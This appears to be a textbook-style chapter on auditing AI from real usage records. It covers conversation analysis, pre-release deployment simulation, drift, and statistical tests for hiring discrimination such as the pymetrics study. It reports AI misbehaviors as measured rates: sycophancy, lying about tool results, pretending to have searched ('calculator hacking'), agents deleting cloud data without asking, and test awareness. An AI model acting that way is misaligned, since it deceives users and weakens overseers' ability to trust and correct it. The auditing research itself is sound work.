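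A transcript may not show whether the user got what they needed. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) asked 26 college students to submit ChatGPT conversations along with notes on what they had wanted and how it went. Average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, but the students reported that 23.1 percent of the tasks had failed. Conversations with several turns failed 2.5 times as often as single exchanges, so a long conversation may indicate difficulty rather than interest. The students chose which conversations to submit, so these figures are not failure rates for ChatGPT in general.

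Usage records also describe only the model that produced them, so a company about to release a new model cannot learn from them how the new model would have replied. Comparing two models already in use is difficult too, because people choose which one to use. If programmers prefer one model and students prefer the other, the models' behavior rates may differ because the two groups ask different things.

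### Analyzing conversations without reading them

People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers, so a company cannot just hand the transcripts to an auditor. Clio has a language model, Claude, read them instead. For each conversation, Claude answers a question such as what the user wanted, leaving out personal information. The system groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster. The system drops clusters with too few conversations or users, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private details. Analysts see the descriptions and counts, but not the conversations.

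*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) applied Clio's methods to 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025. A model first selected the 308,210 in which Claude's reply depended more on judgment than on facts. Claude then named the values its replies expressed, using 3,307 different labels. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4 percent of these conversations and "transparency" in 17.4 percent. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0 percent, typically when the request was likely to break Anthropic's usage policy. Human reviewers found the extracted values accurate 98.8 percent of the time.

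Even with that accuracy, some rates are more meaningful than others. A reviewer who accepts "transparency" as a label might have accepted "honesty" for the same reply, so the frequency of any one label depends partly on Claude's choice of words. The 3.0 percent figure is easier to interpret because resistance was one of a fixed set of categories. But it covers only the subjective conversations, and Huang and colleagues did not measure resistance in the other 56 percent.

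*Claude's values across models and languages*, Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, also used fixed categories. Anthropic merged the labels into 339 values and had Claude mark each as present or absent in 309,815 conversations, drawn equally from three models and 20 languages. After adjusting for task, topic and the values users expressed, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 leaned toward caution and depth, while Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward warmth and deference. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic. The differences between models were small, at most about a quarter of a standard deviation from the overall average. Equal sampling makes these comparisons more precise, but an average over the whole sample would not describe ordinary traffic, where some languages are much more common than others.

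Other studies measure a specific harm. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6 percent of a million conversations sought personal guidance. In a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, the study reports that Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or praise, in 9 percent of guidance conversations. The rate was 25 percent in conversations about relationships and 38 percent in those about spirituality.

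With enough conversations, an auditor can also measure rare behaviors. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined how far Claude might weaken users' control over their own beliefs, values and actions. In 1.5 million conversations, Anthropic found the potential for severe disempowerment in roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, depending on the domain. Even the lower rate would mean 150 cases, which gives a relative standard error of about 8 percent. The definition of disempowerment adds more uncertainty than the sample size does, because a transcript can show that a user relied heavily on Claude's advice, but seldom whether the user's judgment suffered.

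In 2026 Anthropic also let outside groups write the questions. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic ran each group's questions on about 250,000 conversations using Anthropic Insights, the current name for Clio. The researchers could publish unflattering findings, but they never saw a conversation, and Anthropic decided which results to release. It redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the clusters for each group. The pilot excluded Team and Enterprise customers, as well as customers of the API, which lets other companies build products on Claude.

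According to the appendix, the wording of a question can produce false reports of the problem it is meant to count. If researchers ask Claude to name a fault in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing went wrong. Claude's instructions for describing clusters also favor clear statements of harmful behavior, which can make minor faults sound serious. Anthropic withheld all answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions. It advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to pick out the relevant conversations with a separate classifier first.

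Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and could not, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. This test does not show how safe such summaries are, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies ways to extract private information from Clio's output.

### Simulating a deployment before release

Deployment simulation uses old conversations to study a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure they developed at OpenAI, which has five steps:

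1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with a released model, and keep each conversation up to that message. They call this a prefix.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. They fix a grader for each known behavior and measure how often it appears. That rate is the forecast.
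5. If the company releases the model, they apply the same graders to its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The simulation covers only one reply, so it cannot show how users would react to the new model over a longer exchange. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They excluded users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, temporary chats, employees, business and API customers, the coding product Codex, and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 behaviors: 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and nine forms of misaligned behavior, such as lying about the results of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking graded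 both the simulated and the real replies, so a consistent grading mistake could affect both measured rates without making the forecast look wrong.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered predictions on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use these later predictions.

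### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares 60 forecasts, one for each of 20 behaviors in each of three releases, with the rates in real use. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the forecasts and the real rates was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

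The high correlation is limited evidence of the simulation's accuracy, because some of these behaviors are more than 100 times as common as others, and the common ones tend to stay common. Any forecast that gets this broad ordering right will have a high correlation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates that Williams and colleagues published, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the outcomes, compared with about 0.87 for the old GPT-5.2 rates used as forecasts without any simulation.

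Predicting whether a behavior will become more or less common is a harder test. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, on nine kinds of disallowed content. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction 12 times (92 percent) and Challenging Prompts 7 times (54 percent). Three of the six errors for Challenging Prompts were ties, because those prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models. Without these three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times. Because an auditor cannot know before a release which rates will change this much, the results for all 27 changes also matter. Among these, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

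Forecasting the rates themselves proved harder still. The simplest alternative is to assume that every rate will stay where it was in the last release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this assumption on 11 of 20 behaviors, but on the overall score that the team had chosen in advance, it did no better (p = 0.66). That score depends on how probable each forecast made the counts that the team later observed. A few of the rates, per 100,000 replies, show where the simulation gained and lost:

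| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, but it greatly underestimated the rate of fabricated facts, and these two results nearly cancel in the overall score. The largest relative error was for calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser while acting as though it has run a search. The simulation predicted 17 cases per million replies, but the real rate was 352, about 21 times as many. Assuming the rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's would have been off by a factor of only about three.

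The simulation did better on behaviors whose rates changed more. It was more accurate than the last release's rates for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. An auditor could therefore start from the last release's rates and treat a large simulated change as a reason to investigate.

The evidence that the simulation forecasts rates better than Challenging Prompts is also weak. The simulation was closer on six of nine behaviors, with a p-value of 0.047 for the overall score. But the team does not treat this result as confirmation, because it had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. With the predictions registered before the release, the p-value was 0.13.

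The team knows of only one significant new kind of misbehavior in this period, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran their automated auditor on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, it found the behavior. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behavior was fairly common and already known to them. OpenAI says the method, at the scale of these experiments, cannot be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

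### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product, or because people bring different requests to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these errors after the release by also running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations. They could then compare three rates for each behavior:

- A, from GPT-5.4 on prefixes from GPT-5.2 conversations (the forecast)
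- B, from GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations
- C, from GPT-5.4 in real use

B and C come from the same population of conversations, so B/C measures the error from the simulated environment. A and B use the same environment, so A/B measures the error from the source of the conversations. Multiplying them gives the total error:

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

Suppose the real rate is 40 in 100,000, B is 10 and A is 8. The environment lowers the estimate by a factor of 4, and the older conversations lower it by a further factor of 1.25, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 5. If A were 20, the older conversations would double the estimate, partly canceling the environment's error, and the forecast would be too low by a factor of 2.

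For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated replies with different software from the real product, which it has since corrected. This is encouraging for the method because a developer can fix software more easily than it can predict what users will ask, but the 2.5 comes from removing one source of error, not from a new forecast. The four models were also similar products released within a few months of one another. A release that let people do something quite new with ChatGPT could change their requests far more.

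### Simulating models that use tools

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run commands and contact other services, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. The files may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the auditor wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to online services. A model then tried to tell real work from simulated work. It mistook simulated work for real work 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the imitating model had none of these resources, the rate was 11.6 percent.

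OpenAI has since used the method on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it ran Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged serious misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and it cannot come from differences in what users asked, since both models had the same tasks. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers may give the models different work.

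Evaluation awareness can still occur when simulations use real conversations. In the chat experiments, a detector classified 5.1 percent of simulated GPT-5.2 conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4 percent for real ones. But in the coding simulation, Astra's written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a possible test, it still found about 57 percent fewer serious flags for Astra.

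### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's recent conversations, but they can run a weaker version of the simulation on public ones. WildChat is a public dataset of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by people who agreed to do so in return for free use of ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The rates of behaviors in these replies differed from those in real use by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a behavior 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

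Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real ones. About 95 percent of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Estimates this precise can separate common behaviors from rare ones, but they can't be used to check compliance with a numerical limit. About two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting. For the six behaviors most closely connected with tools and long tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

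Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, which can reveal, for example, uncertainty that its answer leaves out. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviors rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models, made by four developers, to 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. The judge, an OpenAI model, may have favored OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it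 was also an OpenAI model and could share that preference. Only OpenAI's models had rates from real use to compare with, so nobody yet knows how well WildChat predicts the other models' behavior in use.

### Changes after release

A behavior's rate can change after release even if the company keeps the same model. Williams and colleagues measured weekly rates for three of the deployments. For the typical behavior, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also updated its system prompts during this time, so changes in what people asked do not account for all of the variation. An auditor who examines a single week could easily mistake a temporary rise for a lasting one.

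Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, explain why hospitals cannot rely on their usual assumptions about drift. A model trained to predict sepsis in one group of patients tends to become less accurate as the patients change. A general language model was not trained specifically for those patients, so its accuracy need not decline in the same way. Its behavior can still change with new prompts, new medical knowledge or a different use, and the vendor may update the model without telling the hospital. Kellogg and colleagues recommend monitoring the abilities that several tasks share. For example, if three summarizing tools each occasionally leave out information, the errors in any one tool may look random, but the combined reports might show that they occur when the patient's record is too long.

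An auditor can look for the source of drift by rerunning a fixed set of prompts each time it takes a regular sample of real use, with the same grader for both. If the rate of a behavior rises in real use but not on the fixed prompts, people are probably asking for different things. If both rates rise, the company has probably changed the model or its instructions.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that tests of a model cannot by themselves establish how a product built on it will behave. They write deployed behavior as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the surrounding software and instructions, and C is the context, including the users and any human oversight. For example, two medical assistants might use the same model, but one answers a question about a drug interaction immediately,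 while the other must first ask about allergies and current medicines. Any test of the model alone would give the same result for both.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested three models with four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. Instructions to help users check the answers raised one model's score on that behavior to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. A safeguard that works with one model may therefore fail when a company switches to another.

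Tests of models still have some value despite this argument. WildChat's old conversations gave useful estimates of ChatGPT's behavior in ordinary chat, even though the product and its users had changed a great deal. Estimates for behaviors involving tools were much worse. A hospital that builds an assistant on the same model, with its own instructions, records and patients, would need to measure how that assistant behaves in use at the hospital.

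## Finding group disparities in records of real decisions

Records of real use can also show whether a system's decisions favor some groups over others. If software has screened an employer's applicants, an auditor can compare the share of each group that the software recommended. The auditor can do this without querying the model but needs to know who applied, what the software decided and which group each applicant belongs to.

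### The impact ratio and the z-test

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favorable decision, such as a recommendation for an interview. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If software recommends 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

Four US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted a threshold for this ratio in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

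A low ratio can easily arise by chance when few people apply. If software recommends 3 of 5 men and 2 of 5 women, the ratio is 0.67, but one different decision would have made the groups equal. Auditors therefore also use a two-sample z-test, which compares the gap between two selection rates with the gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the rate of the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is their combined selection rate. A z of 1.96 or more is significant at the 5 percent level. In the example with five men and five women, z is only 0.6.

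With 10,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50 and 48 percent give a z of about 2.8 but an impact ratio of 0.96. Auditors therefore usually look for a ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant.

The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or denials. If a bank approves 98 percent of one group and 95 percent of another, the impact ratio is 0.97, yet the bank turns down the second group two and a half times as often. Reporting the selection rates alongside the ratio lets readers see both comparisons.

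### Pooling several jobs

Suppose a vendor's software screens 100 White and 100 Black applicants for each of two jobs:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black-to-White ratio | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job one | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.20 | 1.4 |
| Job two | 60 of 100 | 39 of 100 | 0.65 | 3.0 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 | 99 of 200 | 0.90 | 1.1 |

Job two fails both tests. Job one passes both, because although White applicants are selected less often, their impact ratio is 0.83 and the gap is not significant. When the auditor pools the jobs, the advantage for Black applicants in job one offsets much of their disadvantage in job two, and the software passes, even though the higher rate in job one doesn't help Black applicants for job two.

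Pooling jobs can also produce a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose an employer accepts 60 percent of applicants from every group for one job and 20 percent for another. If 80 of 100 White applicants choose the first job and 80 of 100 Black applicants choose the second, the pooled selection rates are 52 percent for White applicants and 28 percent for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.54.

### Four million applications through one vendor

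Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that pooling hid disparities in the records of pymetrics, which sold screening software. They obtained 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The data agreement let pymetrics remove confidential company information from the paper but not block its findings.

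Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. They did not see the employers' final decisions, but they believe employers were very likely to reject anyone the software did not recommend.

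Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3 percent of applications from White people, 56.8 percent from Hispanic people, 53.3 percent from Asian people and 52.5 percent from Black people. The Black-to-White ratio is 0.90, well above the threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had already published pooled results that showed no adverse impact. Bana told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that she had expected the company's algorithms to be an example of best practice.

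The results differed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, the approach US guidelines use for each job. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications sent to the positions in the corrected column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
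| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, allows for the false alarms that hundreds of tests produce. Each test gives a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if the true rates were equal. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with 0.05 × k divided by the number of tests. The last p-value within its limit and all those ranked before it count as significant. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the significant results should be false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in enforcement, since an agency may investigate particular employers whose positions show adverse impact.

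The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.9 percent of all the applications they submitted. 30.7 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives the 25.9 percent as a share of applicants, but it is a share of applications. Both shares are much higher than 10.6 percent because the affected positions attracted many applications. A position with many applicants is also more likely to produce a statistically significant result.

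If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. The study has no record of whom these employers would have chosen without the software, so it cannot establish the summary's conclusion that hiring tools "increase racial bias."

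Disparities by gender alone were rare. After correction, 17 positions showed adverse impact against women and one against men. When the researchers divided applicants by both race and gender, 43.8 percent of Black women's applications and 35.4 percent of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their group. Part of the rise may come from the method, because with more groups to compare, the highest selection rate is more likely to be high by chance, which makes every other group look worse by comparison. The z-test doesn't account for this because it assumes that the auditor chose both groups before seeing the results.

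pymetrics tried to remove disparities from each model before clients used it. Outside researchers, in a study that pymetrics funded, found that the company had constrained the seven models they inspected to avoid adverse impact during training. A model can pass on one set of people and fail on the different set who later apply, though Bommasani and colleagues did not establish whether that happened here.

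The data end in 2022 and come from one vendor whose models scored games, so they are a poor guide to the rates an auditor would find in software that uses a language model to read résumés. The researchers also applied a US standard to applicants around the world. Only 16 percent reported living in the United States, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London.

### People rejected everywhere they apply

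Bommasani and colleagues also examined whether the same people are rejected repeatedly under algorithmic monoculture, where many employers use one vendor. They call it systemic rejection when the software does not recommend a person for any position they applied to.

Some people would have this experience even if employers made unrelated decisions. If k positions have selection rates s₁ to sₖ, the baseline chance of rejection from all of them is

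(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₖ)

The researchers calculated this baseline from the positions each person had applied to. The software rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average. As a rough illustration, if it made four independent decisions at that rate, it would reject about 3 percent of people from all four positions. Among people who applied to four positions, it actually rejected about 10 percent from all four.

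Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions. About 21 of them, or 4 percent, received no recommendation, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 2 to 6 percent. The evidence for the general pattern is much stronger, because systemic rejection exceeded the baseline at every number of applications.

The software's design helps explain the pattern. Companies shared 42 of the models, and the very few applicants scored twice by the same model received the same score both times. More often, different models scored an applicant using the same game results, which pymetrics kept for 330 days. Models that gave similar weight to the same traits would tend to reject the same people.

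For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analyzed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Systemic rejection in that experiment closely matched the baseline (p = 0.69). Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to centralized screening.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and those differences can produce systemic rejection without shared software. Suppose half of all applicants have an 80 percent chance of selection at every employer and the other half have a 40 percent chance. The average is 60 percent, so the baseline rate of four rejections in four applications is 0.4⁴, or 2.6 percent. The actual rate would be the average of 0.2⁴ and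 0.6⁴, or 6.6 percent, even if every employer judged applicants separately. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality and acknowledge that this limits their finding about repeated rejection. The limitation does not affect their measurements of adverse impact.

The researchers also tested whether people could avoid systemic rejection by applying more widely. pymetrics ran 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, with usable results for 939. Each of these applicants received recommendations from at least 52 models. Because nobody applies everywhere, the researchers then drew random sets of models that each person might plausibly have encountered, based on where similar applicants had applied. People needed 25 applications to bring the systemic rejection rate below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 under the baseline.

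Shared software does not always shut out the same people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) considers firms that use one ranking and take turns hiring the best candidate still available. A candidate the first firm passes over can move up the list and get the next job. In the pymetrics study, though, the software compared each score with a fixed cutoff, so an applicant who scored below it gained nothing when stronger applicants found work elsewhere.

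### The cost of splitting by job

Separate tests for each job can reveal disparities that pooling hides, but each test has fewer applicants. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a disparity of a given size. To detect a gap between selection rates s₁ and s₂ with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, an auditor needs about this many applicants in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

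The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the power. For rates of 50 and 40 percent, n is about 385 applicants in each group. With only 100 in each group, the test would detect the same gap about 30 percent of the time. An employer with 400 Black and 400 White applicants would have enough data for one pooled test, but if each group were split evenly across ten jobs, a separate test for each job would detect the gap only about 15 percent of the time.

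A test's power to detect a disparity depends most on the size of the smaller group. In the pymetrics data, the average position had 2,404 applications. With the study's overall racial mix, that would include about 86 applicants recorded as Black and 342 recorded as White. A test would detect a difference between rates of 40 and 50 percent about 40 percent of the time, and less often after a correction for multiple tests. Many of the positions without significant results may therefore have had real disparities.

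A more powerful z-test doesn't make detection reliable when the true impact ratio is at the threshold. If the true selection rates are 40 and 50 percent, the true ratio is exactly 0.8, and the sample ratio will fall below 0.8 only about half the time, however many people apply. An auditor can reliably detect adverse impact under the combined standard only when the true ratio is clearly below 0.8.

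An auditor can combine jobs without pooling their raw selection rates. For each job, the auditor calculates how many Black applicants the software would have recommended at that job's overall rate, subtracts this from the actual number, and adds up the differences across jobs. This is the basis of the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test. The test avoids false disparities that arise because groups apply for different jobs, and it can detect a small disadvantage that recurs across many jobs. But disparities in opposite directions still offset each other. In the two-job example, the differences are +5 and −10.5, and the combined z is again only about 1.1. The auditor therefore needs the results for each job as well as the combined test.

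### When group membership is missing

About 60 percent of applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race, either because they did not report it or because the employer did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues used only the reported data. They expect this to undercount the total adverse impact, because it leaves out affected people and excludes positions with too few reports.

The effect of missing race data on a measured ratio is less predictable. Suppose half of a job's Black applicants report their race, and the software recommends 40 percent of those who report it and 56 percent of those who don't. If it recommends 50 percent of White applicants whether they report or not, the measured ratio is 0.80, but the true ratio is 0.96. If the two figures for Black applicants were reversed, the measured ratio would be 1.12, obscuring the disparity. An auditor can check for either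 error by asking a random sample of the people whose race is missing to report it, provided most of them answer.

Lenders often don't collect race at all, so auditors estimate it from other information. One common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname and address:

P(group | surname, place) is proportional to P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

Suppose an applicant has a surname shared by equal numbers of Black and White people, and lives in a neighborhood that contains 2 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 10,000 of its White residents. The neighborhood doubles the odds that the applicant is Black, from 1:1 to 2:1, so the estimated probability is 67 percent. The method assumes that, within each group, surname gives no further information about where a person lives. It also works poorly for surnames that are common in several groups, and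 it can't account for names changed by marriage.

If the auditor assigns each person to the most likely group, mistakes usually make the groups look more alike. Suppose the true selection rates are 60 percent for White applicants and 45 percent for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. Of the people whom the auditor labels Black, 80 percent are Black and 20 percent are White. Of those labeled White, 95 percent are White and 5 percent are Black. If labeling mistakes are unrelated to selection within each group, the measured rates are

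- labeled Black: 0.80 × 45 + 0.20 × 60 = 48 percent
- labeled White: 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 45 = 59.25 percent

The measured ratio is 0.81, so a disparity that should fail the four-fifths rule passes. The measured gap is 11.25 points instead of 15, which is the true gap multiplied by (0.80 + 0.95 − 1). An auditor who knows how accurate the labels are can divide the measured gap by that factor to recover the true one.

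However, labeling mistakes may be related to selection. Black people in mostly White neighborhoods, whom the method tends to label White, may have higher incomes than other Black applicants. If a lender favors higher incomes, the people labeled Black will have a lower approval rate than Black applicants as a whole, and the measured gap may be too large. Some auditors avoid labels and count a person with a 67 percent probability of being Black as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a White one. This uses more of the information, but it understates the disparity if the lender rejects Black applicants more often than White applicants with the same surname and neighborhood.

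### Why some fairness measures conflict

Selection rates do not show whether the decisions were correct. If a lender's records show who later repaid, an auditor can also compare how often the model makes mistakes in each group. But when the groups have different repayment rates, the model's results generally cannot be equal across groups on every measure.

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 50 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B, 20 would. In both groups, the model approves 80 percent of the people who would repay, and 80 percent of the people it approves do repay:

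| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 40 | 16 |
| Would default, approved | 10 | 4 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 20% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 80% |
| Share of would-be defaulters approved | 20% | 5% |

The model is equal on two measures, but a would-be defaulter in group A is four times as likely to get a loan. The impact ratio is 0.4. These differences follow from arithmetic. If b is the share of a group who would repay, t is the share of those people whom the model approves, and v is the share of approved applicants who repay, then

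share of would-be defaulters approved = t × (1 − v)/v × b/(1 − b)

If t and v are the same for both groups but b differs, the result must also differ, unless the model approves no defaulters. The lender could equalize the approval rates by approving 50 people in group B, but only 20 people in that group would repay, so at least 30 of the 50 would default.

Measures of group disparity can conflict, and this was part of the dispute over COMPAS, a program that scored criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, the program gave high-risk scores to Black defendants more often than to White defendants. The program's maker replied that the same score meant a similar chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. An auditor therefore has to choose a measure based on the harm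 at issue and the law, and should do so before seeing which measure the model passes.

The outcomes in the records may be biased too. Arrests and managers' ratings, for example, are imperfect measures of crime and job performance. Outcomes are also missing for people the system turned down. A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Auditors often use selection rates partly because they don't require outcome data.

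### From a disparity to its cause and legality

A disparity can justify an investigation, but it does not by itself break US employment law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, courts can hold an employer liable for a neutral practice with unequal effects, which lawyers call disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, sets out the steps in such a case:

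1. The person who complains must show that a particular practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person who complains can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

An impact ratio from a company's records is mainly evidence for the first step, and it isn't enough to complete that step. In job two of the earlier example, the software recommended 60 of 100 White applicants and 39 of 100 Black applicants. Suppose the job requires a license that all the White applicants hold but only 65 of the Black applicants do. If the software recommends 60 percent of license holders in each group and nobody else, it will produce these numbers. The license requirement then accounts for the whole disparity.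 If the job is driving a truck, the employer can probably justify requiring a truck driver's license. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), by contrast, the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma and an intelligence test, because neither was significantly related to job performance.

The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion would make such cases much harder to win. It presumes that selection procedures are job-related and concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to make decisions based on race. It still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of federal equal employment agencies object that the opinion conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice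 joined.

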